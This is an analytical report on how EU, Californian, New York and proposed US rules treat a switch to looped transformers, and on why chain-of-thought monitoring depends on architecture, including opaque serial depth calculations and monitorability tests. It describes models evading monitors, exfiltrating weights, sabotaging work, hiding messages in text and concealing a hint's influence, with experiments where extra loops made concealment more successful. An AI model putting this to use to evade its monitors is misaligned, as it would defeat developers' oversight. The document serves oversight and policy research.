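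A company that has signed the Code has to prepare a Model Report before it puts a model on the EU market. The report goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Several of its required contents bear on architecture:

- a high-level description of the architecture, and of how the model differs from others the developer has put on the market
- the reasons for accepting the model's risks, and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold
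- a description of the safety mitigations and their limitations
- information about "material changes in the systemic risk landscape", such as a novel architecture that materially improves efficiency or capabilities, or a chain of thought that is less legible to humans

A developer that released a looped transformer would therefore have to tell the AI Office about the loop. The example of a less legible chain of thought also very nearly describes silent invalidation. But a description of the loop doesn't show whether the developer's monitor still works, so the AI Office would also need test results.

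The Code requires evaluations to assess how effective safety mitigations are, in proportion to how much the developer's case for accepting the risk depends on them. Evaluations must also consider how likely a mitigation's effectiveness is to change. On a natural reading, a developer whose case relies heavily on a CoT monitor would have to test that monitor on the new model. This is the closest that either the EU's or California's rules come to requiring re-validation, although the Code doesn't specify how to test the monitor or how well it has to perform.

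The duty is less clear for tools that a developer uses only during evaluation, such as reading the chain of thought to see whether a model is deliberately failing a test. The Code requires evaluations to have "internal validity", meaning that methodological flaws don't undermine the results. One suggested way to show this is with readable reasoning traces that represent the model's "inner workings". A developer with a looped transformer would struggle to claim that its traces do this, but it could use another suggested method, such as large samples or repeated runs.

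### When a developer has to update the report

Once a model is on the market, the developer must update its Model Report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has materially undermined the case for accepting the risks. OpenAI's framework uses the same test, but Samwald and colleagues give more examples of such grounds. A condition that the developer listed in advance may have occurred. The model's capabilities or propensities may have changed because of an increase in inference compute, the computing power a model uses while it works. New developments may have undermined the external validity of earlier evaluations, meaning how well their results predict the model's behavior outside the test.

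The external validity example could matter a lot for a new architecture. Suppose researchers show, a year after a looped transformer goes on sale, that such models can hide long plans from their monitors. The developer would then have good reason to think its assessment was wrong and would have to update its report, even though the model hadn't changed.

The deadline for updating the report depends on what prompted the update. If a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update, it must finish a full risk assessment and update the report before the changed model reaches the market. For other updates, it has "a reasonable amount of time". In both cases, the developer must give the AI Office access to the updated report within five business days of approving it internally.

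Developers also have to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (such as the tools it can use) haven't changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one for every systemic risk.

Like OpenAI's version, this clause has a weakness: much depends on what the developer believes. A developer that hasn't retested its chain-of-thought monitor may conclude that it has no grounds for an update. The AI Office could reply that a loop in the architecture is reason enough to doubt the monitor. That is the better reading, because the clause is meant to protect against outdated assessments, but the text allows either.

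### Relying on an earlier model

The Code lets a developer do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference is usually an earlier model whose risks the developer has fully assessed and found acceptable. The developer makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk, and the new model has to meet three conditions:

- The developer doesn't foresee any materially different way for the harm to come about.
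- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, leaving aside small gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference, including in "relevant architectural details", that it could reasonably foresee materially increasing the risk.

Architecture is therefore one of the things a developer has to compare, but it doesn't have to match. A looped transformer can qualify as long as the developer doesn't foresee the loop making the model more dangerous.

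That conclusion could be fair for biological weapons, because a looped model with the same scores probably contains about as much knowledge as the old one. It is much harder to defend for loss of control, a systemic risk that the Code requires every signatory to assess. The Code lists "lack of appropriate model explainability or transparency" as a possible source of risk, and a loop that lets a model plan further without writing anything down is clearly relevant to that. A careful developer would not use the exemption for this risk, whatever the benchmarks showed.

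A wrong decision here would be serious because the exemption removes some of the checks most likely to reveal a broken monitor. The developer no longer has to use independent external evaluators for that risk or give outside researchers free access to the model and its chains of thought. It must still justify the exemption in its Model Report, so the AI Office has a chance to object.

### New model or new version?

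Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, the main run that builds its general abilities, and includes anything the same developer does to the model afterwards. A looped transformer trained from scratch is therefore a new model and needs its own Model Report. If a developer instead makes one by rearranging the layers of one of its existing models and training it further, the result counts as the same model, and the developer has to reassess it only if the conversion gives grounds for an update. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

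Companies that modify another developer's model face a different test. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they take on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. A start-up that downloaded an open model and converted it to a looped design with a tenth of the original compute would normally fall below that threshold. The original developer wouldn't have made the change, and the start-up wouldn't owe the AI Office a report on it.

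### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), this total includes computing used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The strictest duties apply to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

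A developer has to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). The statute doesn't define "substantially modified", but large developers have to explain in their frameworks how they decide when a modification is big enough to require a report. A developer could reasonably choose a test based on capability. Under that test, a redesigned model with similar scores would not require a new report.

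The report covers matters such as the model's release date, intended uses and kinds of output. Large developers also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved, but no developer has to describe the model's architecture.

SB 53 also gives legal force to promises that used to be voluntary. Large developers must write, publish and comply with a safety framework, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). They must review it at least once a year and, if they materially change it, publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. But the law enforces only what the framework says. A company that promised to run a CoT monitor would still comply if it kept running that monitor on a looped transformer. If it had also promised to re-validate its monitors after every redesign, it would be legally bound to do so, which may discourage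 companies from making that promise.

The law's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk may offer stronger protection. If a developer cited a monitor's results on an old model as evidence that a looped model was safe, a prosecutor might call that misleading. The law allows the defence that the developer made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds, but this defence would be weaker if the developer's own researchers had warned that the monitor depended on the architecture.

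CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that an earlier version of the bill went further and would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. The auditor would have checked whether the company had substantially followed its own protocol, so the audit might still have missed a monitor that ran as promised but no longer worked.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments agreed with the legislature brought it close to California's law, including the threshold of 10^26 operations and the reliance on published frameworks, so it raises the same question of when a redesign counts as a substantial modification. A change of architecture isn't a safety incident, so it doesn't trigger New York's stricter reporting deadline of 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

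### Proposals in Congress

In its December 2026 article *The strongest AI bills yet*, the publication Transformer described three major federal proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act has the longest history. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered an early draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Obernolte introduced the Act in July, with Trahan among its cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that it would require model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and ongoing assessments, with duties that depend on the developer's size. These are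 all documents and reviews, and the summary doesn't mention any testing method. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Trahan has since proposed a revised version of the Act, which is the one Transformer describes.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. A looped transformer trained from scratch would presumably need approval, and the regulator could ask for evidence that the developer's monitors still worked. Because the approval requirement is tied to release, it would offer less protection against a model that a company used only internally.

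The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would give the government the most access to developers by placing evaluators inside their companies, where they could learn about a new architecture long before release. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Because this liability doesn't depend on any particular test, developers would have a reason to check their monitors even where no rule required it. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

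All three proposals appear to leave the choice of tests largely to the regulator. The regulator could then replace a test that didn't suit a new architecture without waiting for Congress. To do so, it would have to find out that the architecture had changed and have staff who understood why that mattered.

### Training compute as a stand-in for danger

Most of these rules apply only above a certain amount of training compute, the number of computing operations used to train a model. The EU presumes that a model has the "high-impact capabilities" that create systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's threshold is 10^26. Compute is convenient because developers can estimate it fairly easily before training starts. More compute has also generally meant a more capable model, though the European Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that compute is an imperfect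 proxy.

Training compute is a less reliable proxy for capability when a new architecture gets more out of each operation. Suppose a new design is three times as efficient as an ordinary transformer. A model with that design trained with 4 × 10^24 operations would be about as capable as a transformer trained with 1.2 × 10^25, but only the transformer would cross the EU's threshold. Anthropic's former measure of effective compute would have corrected for this, but the legal thresholds count raw operations. The EU also leaves out compute spent on exploratory research, so the experiments that led to the new design wouldn't count either.

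Inference compute is a separate problem. A developer might train a looped transformer to run its layers four times for each token, then let customers run them sixteen times on hard problems. If the extra loops helped, the model would become more capable with no change in its training compute. The EU's Code partly addresses this by treating an increase in inference compute as a possible reason to update the Model Report and by requiring testers to adapt the compute they use. But the Code applies only to models already classified as posing systemic risk, and that classification usually starts with training compute.

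Looped transformers also make it easier to get the calculation wrong. For some ordinary transformers, the Commission's guidelines offer a shortcut:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters (mainly the model's weights) and D is the number of training tokens. The formula assumes that the model uses each parameter once per token. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, it gives 1.8 × 10^25 operations, above the threshold. A looped model with half as many parameters that ran every layer twice would need about the same compute, but the formula would give 9 × 10^24, just below the threshold. The true figure would be double the reported one, while the guidelines allow an error of only 30% of the reported figure. A developer should therefore count the operations in each full pass, which is the more general method the guidelines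 describe.

The European Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, and it can adjust the threshold to account for better algorithms. However, developers must notify the Commission only when a model meets the compute criterion, so it might have to learn about a model below the threshold from someone else. California has no similar power to designate models. *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need more legislation.

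This matters less for the largest developers, whose models are likely to exceed the thresholds even with a much more efficient design. The Code's drafters were more worried that the EU's threshold would cover too many models. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the Code, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years, and urged the Commission to explore thresholds based partly on capability. Such thresholds would help with efficient architectures but wouldn't reveal that a model had become harder to monitor.

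### The same redesign under each set of rules

Suppose a large developer replaces its transformer with a looped version. It trains the new model from scratch with the same compute as the old one, 3 × 10^26 operations, and the two get similar scores. The developer has signed the EU's Code and sells its models in Europe, California and New York.

| Rules | Who must be told | What must be re-tested | By when |
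|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | The Commission, about the training compute; the AI Office, about the architecture and risks | All systemic risks, and the mitigations that the safety case depends on, with less testing where the model counts as similarly safe | Notice within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the threshold; testing before sale; Model Report by the time of sale |
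| California's SB 53 | The public, through a transparency report that need not mention architecture | Whatever the developer's own framework requires | By deployment |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California | From 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act | Nobody yet | Nothing yet | No date, because none is law |

Developers will usually notify the EU before training starts, because they plan their compute in advance. The notice must include the estimated compute and how they estimated it, but it doesn't have to describe the architecture, so the AI Office may learn that a large model is coming months before it learns about the loop. If the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, it can also accept the full Model Report up to 15 business days late. The developer must then send an interim report, which still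 has to cover any material changes to the risk landscape, including a less legible chain of thought.

The public might not learn about the loop. Signatories publish summaries of their Model Reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. The public wouldn't learn about the loop from California's transparency report either.

If the developer converted its existing model instead, its obligations would depend much more on its own judgement. In Europe it would need to reassess the model before release only if it had reasonable grounds to think the loop undermined its earlier case. In California it would need a new transparency report only if the conversion counted as substantial under its own framework. A developer that saw the loop as a way to save money, with no effect on risk, could plausibly decide neither rule applied.

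The developer might also use the looped model only inside the company, perhaps to write code or run experiments. The EU's Code still calls for continuous risk assessment during development, with lighter tests at points the developer chooses, but the Model Report isn't due until the model goes on the market. California requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. These developers' frameworks must also cover the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. A weakened monitor is relevant to that risk, but the developer could include it in the summary only if it knew the monitor had weakened.

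## Why chain-of-thought monitoring depends on the architecture

A developer that switches to a looped transformer can't report that its chain-of-thought monitor has weakened unless it understands why the monitor worked. Such monitoring works largely because the architecture of an ordinary transformer prevents it from doing much step-by-step work without writing some of it down. Researchers quantify this limit as opaque serial depth, which a developer can estimate before training a model. The estimate depends on a judgement about which parts of a computation people can read, and it doesn't measure whether the model's written reasoning is honest.

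### The argument and its premises

Korbak and colleagues made the argument in July 2025. It has four premises:

1. Causing severe harm without getting caught takes a lot of serial computation, meaning steps that each need the result of the one before.
2. A transformer can do only so many of these steps in one pass through its layers.
3. To do more, it has to write something down and read it back.
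4. People can read what it writes, because it learned to write from them.

"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" argues that on a hard enough task, a transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory, and that by default humans can understand that chain of thought. The paper calls this the externalized reasoning property. It adds that the property doesn't guarantee monitorability, because it means only that some of the reasoning appears in the text.

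### Whether severe harm takes many steps

Korbak and colleagues think that many of the worst risks involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, such as a model copying its weights out of a company's systems or sabotaging the company's work. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, gives the example of a model that starts an unauthorised copy of itself inside the developer's network. Such a model could consider many plans at once, but it would have to develop the plan it chose through revisions that each build on the last.

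Some harm takes little reasoning. An AI agent with control of a company's servers could delete the backups with one command, without first writing out a plan that a monitor could catch. Korbak and colleagues call it an open question whether the most serious harms need difficult reasoning, and they expect more exceptions as people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes tasks. The premise that serious harm requires such reasoning seems reasonable for a long covert campaign but weak for a quick opportunistic act, where a monitor has to rely on the model's habit of thinking out loud.

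### How much a transformer can do in one pass

Computer scientists can describe any computation as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine values into one. The depth of a circuit is the length of its longest path from input to output. It measures how many steps have to happen one after another, no matter how many others happen at the same time.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that, without a chain of thought, transformers with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called AC⁰. These are problems that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve however long the input becomes. The class excludes even deciding whether a long string of bits contains an odd number of ones. With T steps of chain of thought, a transformer of fixed depth can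 solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve. In the paper's experiments, writing out the steps greatly improved accuracy on tasks that are hard to do in parallel, such as repeatedly squaring a number, especially when the model had few layers.

The theorem describes what happens as inputs grow without limit. A real model has a finite input and perhaps 60 or 100 layers, and the theorem can't be used to work out how much scheming such a model could do in a single pass. In the star-shaped puzzles described earlier, the limit depended heavily on how the model was trained. Developers can also train a model to do in one pass what it previously did in several written steps. A single pass does have a limit, but nobody knows where it lies for the tasks that matter, and a model can get closer to it without any change in architecture.

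### Why the rest has to go through text

Information in an ordinary transformer moves up from each layer to the next. It also moves forward through the text, because attention lets each position use information from earlier ones. But attention in layer 20 uses the output of layer 19, so moving information forward also moves it up a layer. In a 60-layer model, a chain of dependent steps can therefore pass through at most 60 layers, however long the input is. To continue the chain, the model has to write intermediate results as text, which it then processes from the first layer.

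Some evidence suggests that models depend on this route. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) examined models' activations while they wrote out their reasoning. On fairly simple tasks, early activations could already predict the final answer. On compositional tasks, which combine several linked parts, early activations were close to useless for predicting it, and the precise answer emerged only in the last one or two steps of reasoning. We would expect this if the model were working out the answer as it wrote, but it isn't proof, because the answer could have been present earlier without being detected.

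A harder objection is that the model might write down only the innocent part of its reasoning. For example, it could use the text to keep track of an ordinary coding task while working out the sabotage in its activations. Emmons and colleagues ran a stress test of something close to this in 2025, similar to the one in Google DeepMind's plan for scheming. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes the models in that work as struggling to evade a monitor while still doing well on tasks that needed a chain of thought.

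This is the best direct evidence for the argument, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that a sufficiently capable model would eventually succeed, especially if trained to do so. The result also covers only tasks for which the model needs its chain of thought, and a model with a deeper architecture would need it for fewer tasks.

### Why people can usually read the text

A model uses the word "seven" to mean seven because it spent most of its training predicting text that people wrote. Using words in their ordinary sense is the easiest way to predict what a human author will write next. Researchers call the resulting tendency a natural language prior, and nothing in the architecture enforces it.

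Later training, particularly long reinforcement learning, can weaken the prior. Brown-Cohen and colleagues judge that reinforcement learning has so far shaped the text less than pretraining has, but that far more of it could change this. In principle, a transformer could hide a message in normal-looking text so well that no reader could detect it.

Researchers can test for a private code by replacing the model's reasoning with a paraphrase that means the same thing to a human and checking whether performance drops. If it does, the model may have been relying on information that only it could decode. The test can raise false alarms because unfamiliar wording can itself lower performance, so one version first trains the model lightly on both the original and the paraphrased text.

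The results so far are mostly reassuring. Redwood Research cites work in which rewording the reasoning hurt performance moderately, partly because it removed hedging words such as "maybe". It also cites an Anthropic experiment with reasoning from Claude Mythos Preview, in which a base model that learned from paraphrases did about as well as one that learned from the original.

### Measuring opaque serial depth

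The argument relies on words like "long" and "hard", which are too vague for a developer choosing between two designs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use circuit depth because it depends only on the function a network computes, not on how its designers diagram it. Counting layers is less exact, since engineers disagree on what counts as a layer and one layer can involve more serial work than another.

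Their gates can do two things. A gate can combine two numbers by addition, multiplication or another operation where the grouping of the numbers makes no difference, or it can apply a function to a single number. The depth of a network is then:

Depth(f) = min over circuits C of (max over paths P in C of the length of P)

Here f is the function that the network computes, C is any circuit that computes f, and P is any path through C from input to output. The definition finds the length of the longest path in each circuit, then takes the smallest of these lengths. It allows only circuits whose size is at most polynomial in the network's number of parameters, because otherwise a giant table listing the answer to every possible input would count as a shallow circuit for any function.

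Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth of computation between one set of points that people can read and the next. In an ordinary transformer, these points are the tokens. A model that writes 10,000 words of reasoning does a lot of serial work, but its opaque serial depth is only that of one pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues want AI systems to have this combination.

Nobody has a practical way to find the shallowest circuit for a large network, but any correct circuit gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. The network itself is nearly a circuit already. The main adjustment is to split up its sums, because each gate adds only two numbers. Adding four numbers takes two rounds, with two additions side by side in the first and one in the second, and adding 1,024 numbers takes ten.

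Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight (1 step) and applies a simple function called a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero (1 step). That makes 2.
- In the second, each unit multiplies four values by weights at the same time (1), adds the results (2) and applies a ReLU (1). That makes 4.
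- The output multiplies four values by weights (1) and adds the results (2). That makes 3.

The total is 9. The same method can be applied to a real model, Gemma 3 1B, the smallest of four open Google models in the analysis. It has 26 layers. In 22 of them, attention covers only the most recent 512 tokens, and each adds 169 to the depth. In the other four layers, attention covers all T tokens, and each adds 151 + 2 log₂ T. Reading the input and choosing the output add another 48. The total depth is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, or 4,490 at the model's maximum length of 32,768 tokens.

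| Model | Layers | Upper bound by hand | Upper bound by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The largest of these models has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth, because much of the extra size went into wider layers. The software, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues released publicly, takes seconds instead of the hours needed by hand, but it overestimates by about 28% because it misses shortcuts that a person would spot.

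They also ran the software on a mixture-of-experts model, a type of transformer that uses only some of its parameters for each token. The model had roughly as many active parameters as Gemma 3 12B, and the software calculated its depth as 4,096. They concluded that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower than ordinary transformers. The comparison slightly favors the mixture-of-experts model, because it had only 28 layers and they measured it on sequences of only 512 tokens.

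### How depth grows when the architecture changes

A developer can work out from a rough sketch how depth will grow, but exact bounds need a finished design. In the table, L is the number of layers, D is the width (how many numbers represent each token) and T is the number of tokens. The formulas leave out constant factors. The row for looped transformers follows from Redwood Research's rule that total depth is the depth of one loop times the number of loops.

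| Architecture | Where information can travel unread | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Up through the layers, once | L × (log T + log D) |
| Looped transformer with r loops | Up through the same layers r times | r × L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | Up through the layers and along the text | (L + T) × log D |
| Continuous latent chain of thought with N steps | Through N whole passes, one after another | N × L × (log T + log D) |
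| Black-box memory | From one task to the next | No limit in terms of L, T and D |
| Text diffusion | Through one refinement pass, if every draft is readable | Same as one pass |

Doubling the length of the text, T, barely lengthens the computation an ordinary transformer can do without writing it out, because the base-2 logarithm of T rises by only one. A recurrent network passes a hidden state from each token to the next, so its unwritten computation can grow with the length of the text.

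Looping is the mildest of the serious changes. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), Geiping, McLeish and colleagues trained a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters. Two layers turn the tokens into an internal state, four core layers update that state repeatedly, and two final layers turn the result into a prediction of the next token. The core also receives the original input at every loop, which helps keep the process stable. The model has only eight distinct layers, but with r loops a token passes through 2 + 4r + 2 layers, or 132 at 32 loops.

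The model used the extra depth. It solved essentially none of a set of grade-school maths problems with one loop, and between 35% and 42% with 32 loops, depending on the scoring. Geiping and colleagues also trained a version without loops on the same data. At the same early stage of training, the looped model solved about five times as many maths problems as this version, but the gap was much smaller on questions that mostly required recalling scientific facts. Loops therefore helped most on problems that benefit most from serial work, which are also the problems where a monitor most needs the model to write down its reasoning.

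The number of loops can change while the model runs. Geiping and colleagues varied it at random during training, so the finished model could stop early on easy tokens and continue on hard ones. It used about 3.5 more loops on average for questions about moral scenarios than for high-school maths. The depth of such a model depends on its settings and input as well as its design. Redwood Research suggests tracking the maximum depth that a developer uses in practice.

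Developers have several reasons to find latent reasoning attractive. Geiping and colleagues think it seems wasteful to reduce compute-intensive internal reasoning to a single word at each step, and looped models need less memory than models that write long chains of thought. They also hope that latent reasoning will capture kinds of thinking that are hard to put into words, such as spatial intuition. That would make models more capable, but it would also weaken any safety case that depends on reading the chain of thought.

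In COCONUT, a 2024 design with a continuous latent chain of thought, the model feeds its final internal state straight back into the first layer instead of choosing a token. This removes the bottleneck that the argument for chain-of-thought monitoring depends on. Gemma 3 1B chooses each token from a vocabulary of 262,144, so a token can carry at most 18 bits of information. The internal state behind it consists of 1,152 numbers of 16 bits each, about a thousand times as much. A model that passes on the whole state can carry far more information from one step to the next, and nobody can read that state without special tools.

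A model with black-box memory stores activations and retrieves them in later tasks. If it can read from the memory, think further and write the result back, its silent reasoning can build up over any number of tasks. Memory stored as ordinary text doesn't cause this problem.

Text diffusion is harder to classify because a person may be able to read every draft and still not follow the reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example in which the first draft has the answer 8 and the second has 7. The reader can see that the answer changed, but not why. An ordinary chain of thought often includes the explanation, and opaque serial depth doesn't capture that difference.

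### Counting only text with roots in human language

These calculations depend on which points count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose two ways to decide. An analyst can test whether people, or other models standing in for them, can answer questions about the model's reasoning from a given point alone. Or the analyst can look at how training shaped that point. If training taught the model to imitate human writing there, and put little pressure on it to do otherwise, people can probably read it.

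In September 2026 Redwood Research turned the second approach into a stricter rule. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, published a fuller version in November. They count a point in the computation as readable only if it is "natural-language-rooted", which requires three things:

- Pretraining taught the model to produce human-understandable material there. Code, images and audio qualify as well as prose.
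- The model can output only tokens whose meaning comes from that pretraining, apart from a few with a fixed purpose, such as a marker for the end of a text.
- The developer hasn't changed the model so that it treats the tokens as some other kind of data.

They also point out that, under these conditions, the developer must not pass detailed corrections backwards through the tokens during training, the way it does through the layers of a network. Those corrections would adjust the tokens to suit the next layer, regardless of what the tokens mean to a person.

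The rule excludes COCONUT and models that reason in newly invented tokens. It also excludes a more deceptive design in which, between passes, a model's activations are encoded as text that looks like readable English and then decoded.

The two groups disagree about models that pass on a weighted mixture of possible tokens instead of choosing one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues still count the mixture as interpretable because it is made up of ordinary words, while Sheffield and colleagues don't because the model wasn't pretrained on such mixtures. For a model that takes 1,000 such steps, the opaque serial depth differs by a factor of 1,000 depending on which view is used.

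Text diffusion models can also be either shallow or deep. A model that passes only draft text between its steps counts as shallow. Google's DiffusionGemma counts as deep because it also passes activations, although Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* that it keeps most of the transparency of an ordinary chain of thought.

For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give a simple approximation:

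depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ length⌉ + 17)

The half-brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. For a model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a maximum length of 131,072 tokens, the logarithms are 13 and 17. Each layer therefore contributes 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86, and the whole model has a depth of 5,160. Doubling the width would raise the depth to only 5,400. Running all the layers twice for each token would raise it to 10,320, and taking 1,000 latent steps before writing anything would raise it to 5.16 million.

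Depth has grown slowly so far. No open model with a readable chain of thought exceeds 17,000 on this measure, and Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. Redwood Research estimated in the September version that depth rises with roughly the eighth root of training compute. If compute keeps growing fivefold each year, depth will grow by about 22% a year and double every three to four years. A developer that loops its model twice doubles the depth in a single release.

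A loop doesn't necessarily make a model deeper, however. A developer could replace 120 ordinary layers with 60 layers that run twice, and the depth would stay about the same. So describing a model as "looped" gives readers little more than a reason to ask for its depth.

### Testing the text itself

Depth puts a limit on how much serial work a model could do in silence. To find out what a model actually reveals, researchers have to test its behaviour. Guan and colleagues, in a December 2025 paper that Brown-Cohen and colleagues summarise, developed three kinds of monitorability test:

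- In an intervention test, the researchers may or may not change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint. The monitor reads the chain of thought and has to work out whether they did.
- In a process test, the model solves a hard problem, and the monitor has to identify the steps it used.
- In an outcome-property test, the monitor has to predict some property of the model's answer from its reasoning. One might ask, for example, whether the answer contains a deliberate mistake.

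Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, show how to turn an intervention test into a score. The difficulty is that a model given a hint may not have needed it, so it would be unfair to expect the monitor to blame the hint every time. They first estimate the share of correct answers that the hint must have caused:

R = (success rate with the hint − success rate without it) ÷ success rate with the hint

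The score is the share of correct hinted answers in which the monitor detects that the model relied on the hint, divided by R and capped at 1. R is the minimum share of correct hinted answers that the hint caused. If a model gets 80% of its answers right with a hint and 40% without, the hint caused at least half of the correct answers, so R is 0.5. If the monitor detects reliance on the hint in 30% of the correct hinted answers, the score is 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 0.6.

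They used this score to test whether looping a model's layers makes it harder to monitor, a question that became pressing after OpenAI reported a large drop in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. They tested two small open models from the Ouro family, which normally run their layers four times, with four, six and eight loops. In some tests they also told the models to conceal the hint's influence.

On three of the eight tasks, more loops made concealment more successful. The smaller model's score fell from 77.9% at four loops to 41.8% at eight on logic, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. The other five tasks showed no comparable drop. The models tended to state that they were using the hint at four loops, but at eight they more often described it as a check on their own work or didn't mention it. Neither shorter reasoning nor worse performance explained the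 pattern.

Wang and colleagues also compared Nanbeige4.2-3B, a model that runs its 22 layers twice, with six unlooped models of similar size or depth. When told to conceal the hint, it averaged 78.8%, while the others ranged from 66.2% to 79.3%. This comparison shows no sign that looped models are generally harder to monitor, but the models also differed in training data and many other ways, and two is a small number of loops.

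The Ouro experiment is the more informative of the two because only the number of loops changes, not the weights. It suggests that extra depth gives a model more opportunity to leave things out of its chain of thought, and that whether it does so depends on the task. But the models are far smaller than commercial ones, and eight loops is double their default, so a frontier model trained with loops from the start might behave quite differently.

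Controllability, the other measure that OpenAI reports in its system cards, covers only how well a model can shape its reasoning on request. Telling some models that a monitor was watching raised their low scores slightly. Researchers then used software to search for prompts that would raise the scores further. These prompts worked on the kinds of instruction used in the search but transferred poorly to new ones. OpenAI calls the test a canary, an early warning that models are learning to shape what they write. It doesn't know why current scores are so low or whether they will stay that way. An ideal test would use a model that had developed bad goals of its own and was trying to evade a monitor, but no developer has such a model available.

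Testers could also measure what a model can do without a chain of thought. Korbak and colleagues recommended this, and it comes closest to measuring what people are worried about. Redwood Research thinks it is valuable but hard to standardise. A model may not try its best when told to answer immediately, so testers could underestimate it. Training it heavily to draw out its full ability might teach it new skills. With an unfamiliar architecture, testers might not agree on which methods are fair.

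### What each kind of measure misses

A developer can calculate depth before training, using only the architecture, the training plan and the intended settings, so depth is the only one of these measures that can inform the decision to build a model. The behavioural tests require at least a partly trained model, and by then the developer has a strong incentive to continue.

The drawback is that depth doesn't reflect what most training does to the text. If long reinforcement learning turned a model's reasoning into gibberish, its depth under Sheffield and colleagues' definition would stay the same. They chose this deliberately, because a measure that depended on the outcome of training couldn't be known before training. They also worry that if legibility counted, developers would have a reason to train their models to write clean English, whether or not it reflected the models' reasoning.

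Measures of depth and monitorability can disagree. A shallow model might score badly on monitorability because it writes in a private code. A very deep model might score well because it describes all its plans without needing to, until later training stops this. A developer that reported only depth would miss the private code, and one that reported only monitorability would have little warning that the deep model could stop describing its plans.

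A model's calculated depth also depends on which gates are allowed. Sheffield and colleagues allow more powerful gates than Brown-Cohen and colleagues, and Redwood Research uses them to combine several small steps into one. By this method, Gemma 3 1B has a depth of at most 1,954, less than half the earlier figure of 4,490. Both figures are valid upper bounds under their own rules. For models with secret designs, Sheffield and colleagues recommend reporting depth as a multiple of a public model's, with both depths calculated the same way.

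Some of the depth may be harmless. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, looks unusually deep because each of its 61 layers twice balances a small table of 16 numbers through many repeated steps. Each balancing adds about 100 to the depth, for a total of about 12,200. But the procedure uses no learned parameters, so the model can't be using it to plan anything. Redwood Research considers this a flaw in its definition and thinks an expert could justify an exception. That seems fair, but a company whose model could use the extra depth to plan might also ask for an exception, and someone would have to decide whether to believe its justification.

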